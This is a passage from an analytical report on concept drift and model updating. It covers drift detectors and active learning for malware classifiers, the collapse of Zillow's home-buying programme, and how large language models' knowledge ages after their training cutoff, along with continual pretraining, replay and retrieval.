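*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, August 2026) compares retraining policies on malware. The researchers trained models to distinguish between five families of malicious apps, using 23,190 apps in total. They sorted each family's apps by date and divided them into batches of 50, with 30 for training and 20 for testing.

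One policy was never to retrain the model, and another was to train a new one on every batch. The other three were to retrain only when a drift detector found a change in the inputs, and each used a different detector. The first detector draws a boundary around the apps in one batch and checks whether the share of apps outside it changes in later batches. The second groups similar apps and checks whether the groups become more or less distinct. The third is a statistical test of whether two successive batches have the same distribution.

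The table gives the average accuracy of a small neural network over all 20 ordered pairs of families. Berruz Chungata and colleagues report retrainings only as shares, so the retraining counts are estimates based on the average of 92 batches per family.

| Policy | Accuracy | Retrainings per pair of families |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 82.5% | 0 |
| Retrain on every batch | 96.7% | 91 |
| Boundary detector | 94.9% | about 32 |
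| Grouping detector | 94.8% | about 38 |
| Statistical test | 93.8% | about 28 |

The boundary detector achieved 87% of the possible gain with about a third of the retrainings. But the study did not test retraining on every third batch, which might do almost as well, as a sparse schedule did at the bank.

The accuracy figures are also optimistic. The team chose each model's settings using the test apps, which it acknowledges gives an upper bound. Labels were available immediately, so a new model could learn from the first 30 apps in a batch before being tested on the other 20. The models were tested on telling two known families apart, which is a different task from recognising malware among benign apps, where new families cause much of the difficulty.

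### Sending only the most informative apps to analysts

All these policies need labels, and analysts can examine only a small fraction of new apps. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 a day by hand, while an antivirus company may receive hundreds of thousands. Active learning is a way of choosing which apps to label. It usually works in a monthly cycle:

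1. The detector classifies the month's apps and gives each one an uncertainty score.
2. Analysts label the most uncertain apps, up to a fixed number.
3. Engineers add these apps to the training data and update the detector.
4. The updated detector classifies the next month's apps.

In Pendlebury and colleagues' test, labelling every app, roughly 3,000 a month, raised DREBIN's AUT from 0.58 to 0.82. Labelling only the most uncertain 1%, about 30 a month, raised it to 0.71, and labelling 5%, or 150 a month, raised it to 0.78, about 85% of the full gain.

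Uncertainty scores can miss a new malware family that resembles benign apps, because the detector may be confident in its wrong answer. Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, try to correct this with a neural network that represents each app as a point. Training places members of the same family very close together, keeps different malware families fairly close, and pushes benign apps away from all of them. A new family is then more likely to land near other malware.

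To score a new app, the method finds the nearest labelled apps and checks whether their labels agree with the detector's prediction. If the detector classifies an app as benign but many of its neighbours are malicious, the app gets a high score and goes to an analyst.

Without updates, a detector's F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. Chen and colleagues then simulated monthly updates on two collections of apps, each containing 10% malware. The table compares their method with the best alternative at each budget.

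| Labels a month | F1, 2013–2018: best alternative | F1, 2013–2018: Chen and colleagues | F1, 2020–2021: best alternative | F1, 2020–2021: Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 200 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| 400 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

On the older apps, the new method held F1 at 0.89 with 50 labels a month, while the best alternative needed 400. With 200 labels, the new method missed 9% of malware, compared with 14% for the best alternative and 38% for a detector that was not updated. It did better partly because it sent analysts examples of the malware family causing the most misses, which the alternative overlooked.

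The newer apps were harder to classify. Raising the labeling budget from 50 to 200 labels, enough to cover about a tenth of all the apps, barely helped, and the detector still missed 28% of malware. No budget in the study restored the original score of 0.99.

Some of the method's advantage may come from continuing to train the existing network each month, while the alternatives started from scratch. Chen and colleagues found that continuing can help considerably. The labeling budgets are also generous. In the older collection, 50 labels a month covered about 1.2% of each month's apps, whereas a large antivirus company labeling 80 of 200,000 apps a day covers 0.04%. This difference matters less if most of the 200,000 are variants of a few families, because one label can then help classify many apps.

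### When the analysts are slow

Chen and colleagues' simulated analysts are faster and more certain than real analysts would be, because they answer immediately and use verdicts that antivirus companies may have settled on much later. Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that such verdicts take about a year to become stable.

A rough calculation shows how much a labeling delay might lower the score. The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 in six months is about 0.04 a month if it is even. With monthly updates and immediate labels, the newest training data are half a month old on average, which lowers the score by about 0.02. If analysts take a month to label the data, the average age is a month and a half and the loss is about 0.06.

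A delay also wastes labels. Suppose 500 apps from a new family appear in one week. One label might make the detector confident about most of them, but until that label arrives, the detector is equally uncertain about them all. It may then use its whole budget of 50 labels on near-copies of the same app.

Castellani, Schmitt and Hammer (2022), in *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments*, studied delayed labels on nine data streams, none of them about malware. Accuracy fell as labels took longer to arrive. To compensate, they guess each pending label from the three nearest labelled examples, giving recent labels more weight, and choose the next example to have labelled as if the guess were right. This was consistently more accurate than an earlier method that needs to know the delay in advance.

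After a drift alarm, the system requested labels at four times the normal rate for 143 examples, then at half the normal rate for the next 857. The total number of labels stayed the same, but accuracy improved considerably because more of them arrived when they were most useful.

This works only if the drift alarm is prompt. ADWIN, which monitors errors on labelled examples, performed well only when analysts labelled more than a quarter of the stream and the labels arrived within about 200 examples. With fewer or later labels, it missed the drift or reported it after the model had recovered. Castellani and colleagues therefore monitored the inputs instead. But in seven of the nine streams, the drift came from deliberately corrupting the most informative inputs, which such a monitor can easily detect. Malware that imitates ordinary apps would probably be harder to detect.

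A detector that labels new apps itself avoids the wait, but its mistakes can corrupt its own training data. Chen and colleagues recount that researchers later found this had happened quickly in DroidEvolver, an earlier system that labeled apps this way.

### Signatures, blocklists and quarantine

Until labels for the model arrive, security companies can add files, developers or network addresses to blocklists. They can also write signatures, which identify known malware by patterns such as a distinctive piece of code.

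The main limitation is coverage, as with the shop's blocklist. A modified copy of a file escapes the blocklist, and a broader signature may also match harmless apps that share the same code. In Haque and colleagues' collection, the labelling software could not assign about 150,000 of the 370,000 malicious apps to a recurring family. A signature for a known family would probably miss many of these.

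A detector can also decline to classify an app when it is uncertain and quarantine the app until somebody checks it. Pendlebury and colleagues tested this by having the detector accept only predictions more confident than three quarters of its past mistakes.

Quarantining apps raised DREBIN's AUT from 0.58 to 0.72 without any new labels, but it held back 10,283 apps, or 14% of the total. Active learning achieved almost the same AUT, 0.71, with 709 labels. If analysts eventually check every quarantined app, quarantine takes almost 15 times as much work as active learning. Quarantine protects users immediately, but it makes some of them wait for harmless apps. The number of quarantined apps rose in the second year, as the detector aged.

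Quarantine did not help MaMaDroid, whose AUT fell from 0.32 to 0.28 even though it quarantined 3,595 apps. Quarantining apps is useful only if the detector's wrong predictions tend to have low confidence, and an ageing detector can make wrong predictions with high confidence.

Another option, which needs no new labels, is to train on a higher proportion of malware so that the detector flags more apps. When Pendlebury and colleagues raised the proportion from 10% to 25%, DREBIN missed 1,036 fewer malicious apps over two years and flagged 1,191 more benign ones. The extra false alarms are worth accepting if a missed app can steal a user's savings, but not if it only shows unwanted adverts.

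### Whether faster updates beat an adaptive opponent

Ordinary drift does not speed up because engineers retrain more often, but opponents may respond to each update. Suppose a new variant of a malicious app goes undetected for L days, until an update catches it, and its author then needs R days to release another. The malware is undetected for this share of the time:

L / (L + R)

This is a simple illustration, not a published result. The table shows why the author's speed matters as much as the detector's.

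| Update lag | Author needs 30 days | Author needs 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 50% | 97% |
| 10 days | 25% | 91% |
| 1 day | 3% | 50% |

A shorter update lag may not help if the malware author also works faster. If both times fall from 30 days to 10, the share stays at 50%.

Faster updates can still make attacks unprofitable. If a malware variant costs $5,000 to develop and earns $1,000 a day while undetected, it loses money when the update lag is below five days. If automation cuts the development cost to $500, the lag has to be below half a day. Faster updating therefore defeats attackers whose variants are expensive to develop, but only shortens the time that cheap variants go undetected.

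None of the experiments can show which case is more common, because recorded apps do not react to the detector in the simulation. The apps' developers were responding, if at all, to the detectors of the time. Some labels may also be wrong, because Haque and colleagues count an app as benign if no antivirus program flags it, so malware that fooled every program would be mislabeled. Both limitations probably make updating look more effective than it would be against a determined opponent.

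Many malware authors may not be so determined. Haque and colleagues found ten families that appeared in every year of their data except 2025, and most of them changed little from year to year. Families that last this long may not be typical, but a detector that has learned to recognise one could remain useful against it for years. Other families changed abruptly, and *TESSERACT* (2024), the extended version of the earlier study, warns that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time.

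Besides shortening the lag, detectors can make it harder to write variants that escape them by relying on behaviour the malware needs. For example, an app that secretly sends premium-rate text messages has to be able to send texts, however often its author rewrites the rest. The detector still has to distinguish the malware from harmless messaging apps that need the same permission.

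## Zillow's home-buying programme

In 2018, Zillow, a US property website, started Zillow Offers, a programme that bought homes for cash, renovated them and resold them. This business is called iBuying. Unlike malware authors, who set out to exploit a detector's mistakes, homeowners could profit from Zillow's mistakes just by accepting an offer that happened to be too high. Zillow could only be sure that it had paid too much when it resold a home months later, and updating the model could not undo the purchase.

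### How Zillow set its offers

Zillow based each offer on the home's current value and a forecast of how prices would change before the resale. On its earnings call of 2 November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) said it had to forecast prices three to six months ahead. It aimed to stay within 2% of breaking even because it wanted to earn a small margin on many sales rather than bet on the housing market.

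Shareholders later sued the company, and a 2024 ruling reprinted in Zillow Group's *Appendix* (2026) summarises their allegations, which are not court findings. The shareholders allege that an algorithm and specialised pricing analysts originally set the offers. By early 2021, they say, Zillow was falling behind its competitors and launched "Project Ketchup" to buy homes faster, with an eventual target of 5,000 a month. Purchasing managers allegedly began adding "overlays", which raised the algorithm's price by up to 7%. According to the complaint, purchases more than doubled in one quarter, and Zillow told investors this was due to better pricing models and strong demand.

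Zillow Group's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), its appeal to the US Supreme Court, describes the overlays as manual adjustments to make the algorithm more accurate. Both accounts may be partly right. The chief financial officer, Allen Parker, said on the earnings call that the forecasts had not kept up with the rapid rise in prices. Offers based on those forecasts would have been too low, so raising the offers could have made them more accurate and also attracted more sellers. But an increase that corrects for rapid growth leads to overpaying once growth slows, unless someone removes it.

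### From rising prices to closure

According to Parker, prices were still rising in the second half of 2021, but much more slowly. A slowdown alone can cause losses. Suppose prices have been rising by 1.5% a month and the model expects this to continue for five months, for a total of 7.7%. If growth slows to 0.5% a month, prices rise by only 2.5%, and the forecast is about 5% too high.

In the second quarter, before the losses, Zillow Offers made a return of 5.76%, almost three times the upper limit of its target range. This was a sign of trouble, because the forecasts were already badly wrong, though in the profitable direction. Parker said Zillow had decided to buy faster because of its good first quarter.

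Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). Zillow Group's *Exhibit 99.2* shows that the value of the company's unsold homes rose from $0.49 billion to $3.76 billion in nine months.

Zillow's home sales that quarter showed little sign of the loss. Without the write-down of unsold homes, the home-buying segment would have made a gross profit of about $68 million, before selling costs and overheads. Many of the homes sold were probably bought in the spring, before growth slowed. The loss appeared only when Zillow compared what it had paid for its unsold homes with what it now expected to get for them.

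| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 September | The third quarter ends |
| 17–18 October | Bloomberg reports that Zillow will stop buying for the rest of the year, and Zillow confirms it, blaming a renovation backlog |
| 31 October | The investment bank KeyBanc reports that Zillow has listed many homes for less than it paid |
| 1 November | Bloomberg reports that Zillow wants to sell about 7,000 homes to investors for roughly $2.8 billion |
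| 2 November | Zillow announces that it will close Zillow Offers and cut a quarter of its workforce |

In its closing announcement, Zillow Group (2021) wrote down its homes by $304 million because it had bought them in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mostly on homes it had yet to buy. Parker said most of these were already under contract at the end of September. The pause in October therefore came too late to prevent almost half of the expected losses.

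### The cost of each month's purchases

According to the complaint, nearly 18,000 homes were overpriced and the total write-down was up to $569 million, or about $31,600 per home. The 7,000 homes that Zillow offered to investors were worth about $400,000 each, so the loss was roughly 8% of the price. The loss includes the expected cost of selling the homes, so forecasting error explains only part of it.

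In the third quarter, Zillow bought about 3,227 homes a month. The table shows the accumulated harm, at $31,600 per home, of buying at this pace, at the target of 5,000 a month, and at the pace of Zillow's sales that quarter.

| Homes bought per month | Loss if Zillow finds the error after 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1,011, as many as it sold | $96 million | $192 million |
| 3,227, its actual pace | $306 million | $612 million |
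| 5,000, its target | $474 million | $948 million |

Zillow's own estimate of up to $569 million in losses corresponds to between five and six months of buying at the third-quarter pace. This assumes the same loss on every home, although homes bought just before the slowdown may have lost less.

### Was drift to blame?

Barton, Zillow's co-founder and chief executive, blamed unpredictable prices. Independent errors on individual homes can't explain the loss, because they mostly cancel out. If the typical error is 10%, the average error over 9,680 homes is only about 0.1%. An average loss of 8% requires something that affected most of the homes in the same direction. Both an overly optimistic market-wide forecast and the overlays would do this.

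Zillow expected its return to fall from 5.76% in the second quarter to between −5% and −7% in the fourth, a drop of about 12 percentage points. Even if every home bought later had the maximum overlay of 7% and the earlier ones had none, the overlays would explain only about seven points of the drop, and the slowdown and other causes would explain the other five. On the same assumption, removing the overlays would have raised the fourth-quarter return from the −6% midpoint to about 1%, within the target range. The average overlay was presumably smaller than the maximum, so the market would account for more of the drop. Still, the overlays may well have given Zillow a reason to close the business after what would otherwise have been only a disappointing year.

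Another possible cause is adverse selection, in which homeowners are more likely to accept an offer if Zillow has overvalued their home. Suppose the offers are right on average, with a standard deviation of 5%, and only the 10% of homeowners with the most generous offers accept. The accepted offers are then 8.8% too high on average. In practice, sellers don't know exactly what their homes are worth, and many care about speed. If the correlation between an offer's generosity and a seller's inclination to accept it is 0.3, the average overpayment falls to 2.6%.

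Barton said that only about 10% of serious sellers who asked for an offer went on to sell to Zillow. Adverse selection could therefore have been strong, but the low rate doesn't show that the accepted offers were the overpriced ones, because it could also mean that most offers were too low. A steady amount of adverse selection also cannot explain why returns changed so much within six months. Adverse selection probably got worse as the forecasts became less accurate, because larger errors give sellers more overpriced offers to accept.

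Zillow first blamed a renovation backlog. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) noted that it soon became clear the company had also overpaid for homes. According to the complaint, Zillow had partly caused the backlog by offering contractors smaller jobs at lower rates, which many turned down. Revenue from home sales fell about $264 million short of the middle of Zillow's forecast, or roughly 680 homes at that quarter's average price.

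A backlog adds holding costs and lengthens the period the forecast has to cover, though it does not by itself make a house worth less than Zillow paid for it. In the earlier example, a delay of two more months raises the forecast error from about 5% to 7%. The backlog therefore made the pricing problem worse, although Zillow attributed the write-down to purchase prices.

The business also had very little room for error. If the market-wide forecast error has a standard deviation of 3%, the result will be more than 2% away from breaking even in about half of all quarters. Zillow had tested its plan on historical data and simulations, but Barton said the errors in 2021 were larger than Zillow had modelled as possible. Tests on a longer or more varied history might have shown that the target was unrealistic even without drift.

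Barton's strongest argument for closing the business was that it would become consistently profitable only at a much larger scale; he talked about 10 or 20 times its current size. At ten times the size, a write-down like the third quarter's would be about $3 billion, close to the $3.2 billion that the whole company had in cash and investments. He thought Zillow could fix its forecasts in most markets, but could not reduce the amount of capital it would have to risk.

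The slowdown was real drift, and the forecasts adjusted to it too late. But drift explains the direction of the error better than the size of the loss, which also depended on how much managers added to the offers and how many homes they bought before the first results were available.

### The shareholders' lawsuit

In the lawsuit, shareholders argue that Zillow praised its pricing models to investors without mentioning the overlays. Zillow contended that it first disclosed the overlays on 9 and 17 November 2021, after it had announced the closure. In September 2025, an appeals court upheld the decision to let the case proceed as a class action. It found that Zillow's earlier statements may have obscured how its pricing model had gone wrong, but it did not decide whether the company had committed fraud.

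Zillow denied fraud. Its lawyers said the company had disclosed the risks of a new business that then failed, according to KSL's *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*. The Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal in October 2026. Hagens Berman (2026), the law firm representing the shareholders, announced a $212.5 million settlement on 28 October.

Stempel reports in Reuters's *Zillow va verser 212,5 millions de dollars pour régler un recours collectif* that Zillow admitted no wrongdoing and expects insurance to cover about $48 million. A judge still has to approve the settlement. A trial had been due in September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*. If the settlement goes through, no court will determine how large the average overlay was or whether managers used it mainly to improve accuracy or to buy more homes.

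### What faster retraining could have changed

Zillow could have learned from other people's home sales that prices were rising more slowly, before it resold its own homes. A model that used those sales sooner could have lowered later offers. At the third-quarter pace, avoiding one month of overpriced purchases would have saved about $102 million. Zillow's asking prices were another early signal. KeyBanc found the problem by comparing them with what Zillow had paid, and Zillow had both numbers as soon as it listed a home.

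However, as in the shop example, retraining more often would have shortened the delay only slightly. If the newest sales data are a month old when training begins and a home takes five months to resell, retraining daily instead of monthly cuts the average time between the newest data and the resale from 6.5 months to six.

Projecting unusual growth six months ahead beats assuming average growth only if the correlation time exceeds about 8.7 months, by the persistence threshold given earlier. The surge of early 2021 may not have lasted long enough. A model that followed it more closely would have made better offers in the spring but could have overshot even more when growth slowed.

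Retraining also would not have removed the overlays. If managers had to meet a target for the number of homes, a lower price from the algorithm might only have led them to add more to it. A new model would not have cancelled the contracts Zillow had already signed either.

A limit on the number of unsold homes would have capped Zillow's losses even if nobody had noticed the slowdown. If Zillow had been willing to lose $100 million on a bad forecast and considered a loss of $32,000 per home plausible, it could have owned or had under contract at most 3,125 homes at any time. With five months between signing a contract and reselling the home, that would have allowed 625 purchases a month, about a fifth of the actual pace. Zillow could have raised the limit as each group of homes sold at the expected price.

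A business limited to 625 homes a month would probably have lost money anyway, since Barton believed it needed to be much larger to make a profit. But with that limit, Zillow could have found out that its forecasts were not good enough while it owned a few thousand homes, before agreeing to buy nearly 18,000 at the wrong price.

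## What language models know after their training data ends

Developers of large language models know from the start that their models are out of date, whereas Zillow found out too late that its forecasts were wrong. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff, the date on which the training data end. Updating a model's knowledge is slow because the model learns most of its facts in pretraining, a long and expensive stage in which it learns to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of text. Training on users' reactions, as Cursor does, mainly changes how a model behaves, so developers need other ways to keep its facts current.

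### Cutoffs and release dates

The table gives the time between the end of each model's cutoff month and its release. The dates come mainly from the developers' pages, including three from Anthropic (*Claude Fable 5.1*, *Claude Fable 5* and *Models overview*), OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*. Astra's announcement date comes from LLM Reference, an independent listing. The cutoff for Gemma 4, a Google model that anyone can download, comes from a training-data summary archived by AIAL, an Irish research group.

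| Model | Training data end | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 4 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 2 months |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | September 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | October 2026 | 3 to 4 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4 months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 5 months |
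| Gemini 3.8 Flash, some subjects | January 2025 | 2 September 2026 | 19 months |
| Gemma 4 | January 2025 | 2 April 2026 | 14 months |

A model's training data keep ageing after its release. Fable 5's newest data were 129 days old at release, and Fable 5.1 replaced it 84 days later. By the formula L + P/2, the newest data were on average 129 + 42 = 171 days old over that period, and the gap before release accounts for three quarters of that age. Customers can keep using an old model after it is replaced, and Anthropic will not retire Fable 5 before 9 June 2027, when its newest data will be 16 months old.

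A new release doesn't always bring newer data. Google gives the same March 2026 cutoff for Gemini 3.6 Flash (released in July), Gemini 3.7 Flash (August), and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In October, Google began automatically sending requests for 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, so customers received new weights but no later cutoff. Claude Fable 5.2 has the same June 2026 cutoff as its predecessor, Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic.

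### Why the effective cutoff can be earlier

Google DeepMind warns that Gemini 3.8 Flash's knowledge of some subjects may end in January 2025, 14 months before the stated cutoff. The likely reason is that Google built each recent Flash model on the one before. The *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) traces the series back to Gemini 3 Flash, and the Gemini 3 family's knowledge ends in January 2025. Later training probably added newer text on only some subjects.

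Anthropic publishes two dates for each model, a training-data cutoff and a "reliable knowledge cutoff". They are the same for Fable 5.1 but can differ. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the training-data cutoff. An unofficial catalogue, otterdays' *Premium museum expansion*, lists February 2025 as the reliable knowledge cutoff.

Even a model trained all at once will know less about the last months before its cutoff than about earlier months, because people keep writing about an event for years. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained models on successive monthly snapshots of the web. On questions about Wikipedia facts from a given month, the models sometimes did best only after training on snapshots from years later.

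Recent snapshots also contain a lot of old text. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, report that only 30–40% of the web addresses in the snapshots they used were new. Earlier crawls had already visited the rest, and some of those pages were unchanged. They cite Cheng and colleagues (2024), who found that effective cutoffs are often earlier than the stated ones.

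### Monthly updates compared with retraining from scratch

Continual pretraining means training an existing model further on newer text instead of starting again. Li and colleagues tested it on 114 snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, dating from May 2013 to July 2024. They ran over 150 experiments. The main ones used models with three billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and worked as follows:

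1. Train the model on 110 billion tokens from the first snapshot.
2. Continue on each of the other 113 snapshots in turn, with about 2.9 billion tokens per snapshot.
3. After each snapshot, test the model on pages held back from every month, past and future.

For comparison, the team trained seven models from scratch, roughly one every two years. These used 1.16 trillion tokens in total, 2.6 times as many as the 440 billion used in a continual run.

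The team measured perplexity, which is lower for better models:

perplexity = exp(average of −log P(token | preceding text))

A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The table shows how much higher or lower each method's perplexity was than that of a model trained on all the months together. The percentages are converted from the logarithms that Li and colleagues report. Some runs mixed in text from earlier snapshots, a technique called replay, and some reduced the learning rate (the size of each training step) from month to month.

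| Method | Earlier months | Current month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | +8.5% | −1.1% | +15.6% |
| New text only, shrinking steps | +6.0% | −0.2% | +16.0% |
| Half old text | +0.7% | +0.7% | +16.3% |
| Half old text, shrinking steps | −0.2% | +1.6% | +16.6% |
| Equal share for every month so far | +0.1% | +4.5% | +17.8% |
| From scratch every two years | −0.3% | +3.8% | +17.7% |

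On general web text, continual pretraining on a mix of half old text, with shrinking update steps, matched periodic retraining when tested on earlier months and beat it on current ones, using 38% as much compute. The advantage on current months comes largely from updating more often, since a model retrained every two years is about a year old on average. In runs with equal numbers of tokens, a model trained from scratch was still better than a continually trained model of the same date. But by a rough calculation, training from scratch for every snapshot would take about 19 trillion tokens, 43 times as many as the continual run.

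The result doesn't hold across 22 general tasks, where the same continual method averaged 49.3%, compared with 50.6% for the final model trained from scratch. The last column also shows that no method prevents ageing, though it probably exaggerates the loss over a few months because the average gap between training and test there is nearly four years.

### When old knowledge disappears

Training on new text alone raised perplexity on earlier months by 8.5%, because the new text changes parameters that the model used to predict the earlier text. Li and colleagues conclude that replay is essential. In September 2026, Öncel and colleagues reported little forgetting without deliberate replay.

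One study further trained six open models, with one to eight billion parameters, on about 6 billion tokens each of educational web pages crawled between the model's cutoff and June 2025. It then tested them on true/false and multiple-choice questions drawn from daily news. Five of the six models improved on events after their cutoff, with an average F1 gain of 0.043, and five of the six improved on events before it, with an average gain of 0.027. Every model's average accuracy on 13 general tests stayed within one percentage point of the original.

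Öncel and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between crawls. If earlier crawls had already visited 60–70% of the addresses, much of the "new" training text is text the model has seen before, so the data include replay by default.

Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026) found much more forgetting without this overlap. In *When to Review*, they updated models using only sentences added to or changed in Wikipedia. The accuracy of TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) on questions about the old text fell from 54.3% to 11.7%. If the questions had four options, like those of the test they imitate, guessing would score 25%, so the model had probably also lost some of its ability to answer in the required format. The accuracy of Llama 3.2 (three billion parameters) fell only from 50.2% to 43.0%.

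Using old text for 20% of the training data raised these scores to 25.2% and 46.2%. Atreya and colleagues did better by choosing which old examples to repeat, using a schedule designed for people learning with flashcards. An example that the model predicts well is repeated after one training step, then after six, then at intervals that grow by a factor of about 2.5. If the model predicts an example badly, it is repeated immediately. With the same 20% limit on old text, accuracy reached 49.0% and 51.6%.

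Overlap can't be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues' snapshots overlapped too: the team removed near-duplicate pages within each month but not between months. Their models went through 113 updates over 11 years, while Öncel and colleagues' went through one, covering about 16 months. Pages from 2013 gradually disappear from later crawls, and forgetting in Li and colleagues' tests became serious only after a few years.

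The tests also measured different things. Perplexity on an old snapshot depends on every word, including dated phrasing and formatting, while the news questions test facts. On Li and colleagues' Wikipedia test, which focuses on names, models trained without replay stayed competitive even on earlier months. The two studies are therefore more compatible than they look. One update on an ordinary crawl seems to do little net damage to a model's factual knowledge, but a long series of updates probably needs replay, especially for material that has become rare on the web.

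A small net change in accuracy can hide many individual losses. On true/false questions about events before the cutoff, the most improved model, OLMo2-7B, got 26.0% of the questions newly right and 9.3% newly wrong. Across 191 combinations of models and settings, models lost about 0.6 correct answers for each one they gained. Some of these changes come from guessing, since a model that guesses on true/false questions will often change its answer. But a better average doesn't help a customer whose product depended on one of the lost answers.

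New knowledge also doesn't explain all of the gains. Five of the six models improved on questions from pages published after the last training snapshot, by 0.028 on average. Öncel and colleagues reasonably present this as evidence against memorisation, but the training data can't have covered those events, so more recent background probably improved the models' guesses. Some models may also have become better at answering this kind of question.

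When Öncel and colleagues tried nine learning rates on the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, its score on the news questions peaked at 0.00003 and fell at higher rates, while its general test scores were still rising at 0.0003. A team that checked only general tests would choose a rate that damages the model's recall of facts.

### New weights, retrieved documents and prompts

An update like Öncel and colleagues' takes much less computation than the original training. Meta trained the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, 2,500 times as many as the update used. The update would take about a day on the team's eight processors, assuming the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token and a speed of 400 trillion operations a second for each processor.

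Most of the delay probably comes from the stages after pretraining, when developers teach a model to follow instructions, adjust it to people's preferences, and test it. Öncel and colleagues recommend updating the model before these stages, so each update requires repeating them. In their tests, the gains from updating remained after training on instructions. Further training on preferences increased the gains in one model and slightly reduced them in another.

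"Fine-tuning" can mean changing all of a model's weights, some of them, or only a small added component called an adapter (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026, *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*). Öncel and colleagues tested low-rank adapters, which resemble the corrections that LiveUpdate makes to advertising models. For the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the score on events after the cutoff rose from 0.484 to 0.534 with the larger adapter and to 0.540 with full training. The adapter needed less memory than full training but took about as long to train. It leaves the original weights unchanged, so removing it undoes the update.

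Retrieved documents and prompts add text to the model's input without changing its weights. This makes them fast, but the model has to process the added text for every request. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens, or $1 for input that OpenAI has stored from an earlier request. Adding a 5,000-token page therefore costs 5 cents per request, or half a cent if the page is already stored. Over a million requests, that adds up to $50,000 or $5,000.

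| Channel | Time to take effect | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model from scratch | Months | Trillions of tokens of training | Is already months out of date at release |
| Continual pretraining | About a day of training for a small model, plus later stages and tests | Billions of tokens of training | Loses some old answers |
| Fine-tuning with an adapter | About the same | About the same, with less memory | Learns too little if the adapter is small |
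| Retrieved document | Minutes, once the page exists | About 5 cents per 5,000 tokens, each time | The model doesn't search, finds the wrong page or answers from memory |
| Instruction in the prompt | Minutes | About 0.03 cents per 30 tokens, each time | Covers only what somebody thought to include |

Retrieval works only if the model searches, finds the right page and then uses it. If each step succeeds a hypothetical 90% of the time, the model gives an up-to-date answer in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73% of cases. A model with a search tool can therefore still give outdated answers.

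The first step is particularly likely to fail, because an outdated fact looks the same as a current one in the training data. A question about "the latest version" should prompt a search, but a request to write code may not. Stating today's date in the prompt gives the model a reason to check, though it doesn't identify which facts have changed. Search may also be unavailable, since Anthropic lets an organisation's administrators disable it.

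A newer model may not be more cautious either. Anthropic (2026) tested models without search on factual questions in 41 subjects, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave more correct answers than Sonnet 5 but also slightly more wrong ones. The test did not focus on recent events, but a model that answers when it should decline is also likely to answer when it should search.

The last step can fail because the weights reflect thousands of pages with the old fact, while the search returns one page with the new one. According to Öncel and colleagues, Dai and colleagues (2025) found that models' accuracy on news questions fell between 2020 and 2024, with a faster decline after the cutoff, and that the decline persisted when the models could use retrieved articles. This shows that retrieval does not fully solve the problem, but not which of the three steps fails.

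### A library that changes after the cutoff

Suppose that on 15 July 2026 a popular data analysis library releases a new version that renames the function `load_table` to `read_table` and reverses the default order in which another function sorts rows. Claude Fable 5.1, with its June cutoff, will keep writing code for the old version, and so will Fable 5.2.

The release dates of the Fable models show how long a change can take to reach a model's weights. A change on 1 February 2026 came just too late for Fable 5's training data, so the first Fable model that could include it was Fable 5.1, seven months later. For a change at the end of June, the delay was only two months. Two models have already come out without the July change in their training data.

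A model may still use a function's old name even if its training data extend past the renaming. Suppose 40,000 web pages use the old name, `load_table`, and 1,000 new pages a month use the new one, `read_table`. If the training data end three months after the change, only 3,000 of 43,000 pages, or 7%, use the new name. A model that reproduced these proportions would write the old name 93% of the time. A version number in the user's request could help the model choose correctly, if enough of the pages mention version numbers.

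Li and colleagues' tests on software documentation show how much libraries differ. The tests used 11 releases of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, from 2021 to 2024, and 16 releases of NumPy, an older numerical library, from 2017 to 2024. The table again shows perplexity relative to a model trained on all the months together.

| Method | PyTorch, current | PyTorch, later | NumPy, current | NumPy, later |
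|---|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | −0.2% | +19.1% | +7.3% | +6.7% |
| Half old text | +3.3% | +20.8% | +3.9% | +4.5% |
| Equal share for every month so far | +12.6% | +26.9% | +3.9% | +4.2% |
| From scratch every two years | +5.9% | +21.7% | +0.8% | +1.5% |

Models trained only on new text were much worse on later PyTorch documentation than on current documentation, but no worse on later NumPy documentation. Replaying older text during training helped with NumPy, which features most in the older snapshots, but hurt with PyTorch, because much of that text predates PyTorch's release in 2016. One mixture of old and new text for the whole model therefore can't suit both libraries. The 19.1% probably includes models whose data ended years before the documentation appeared, so a six-month-old model should lose much less.

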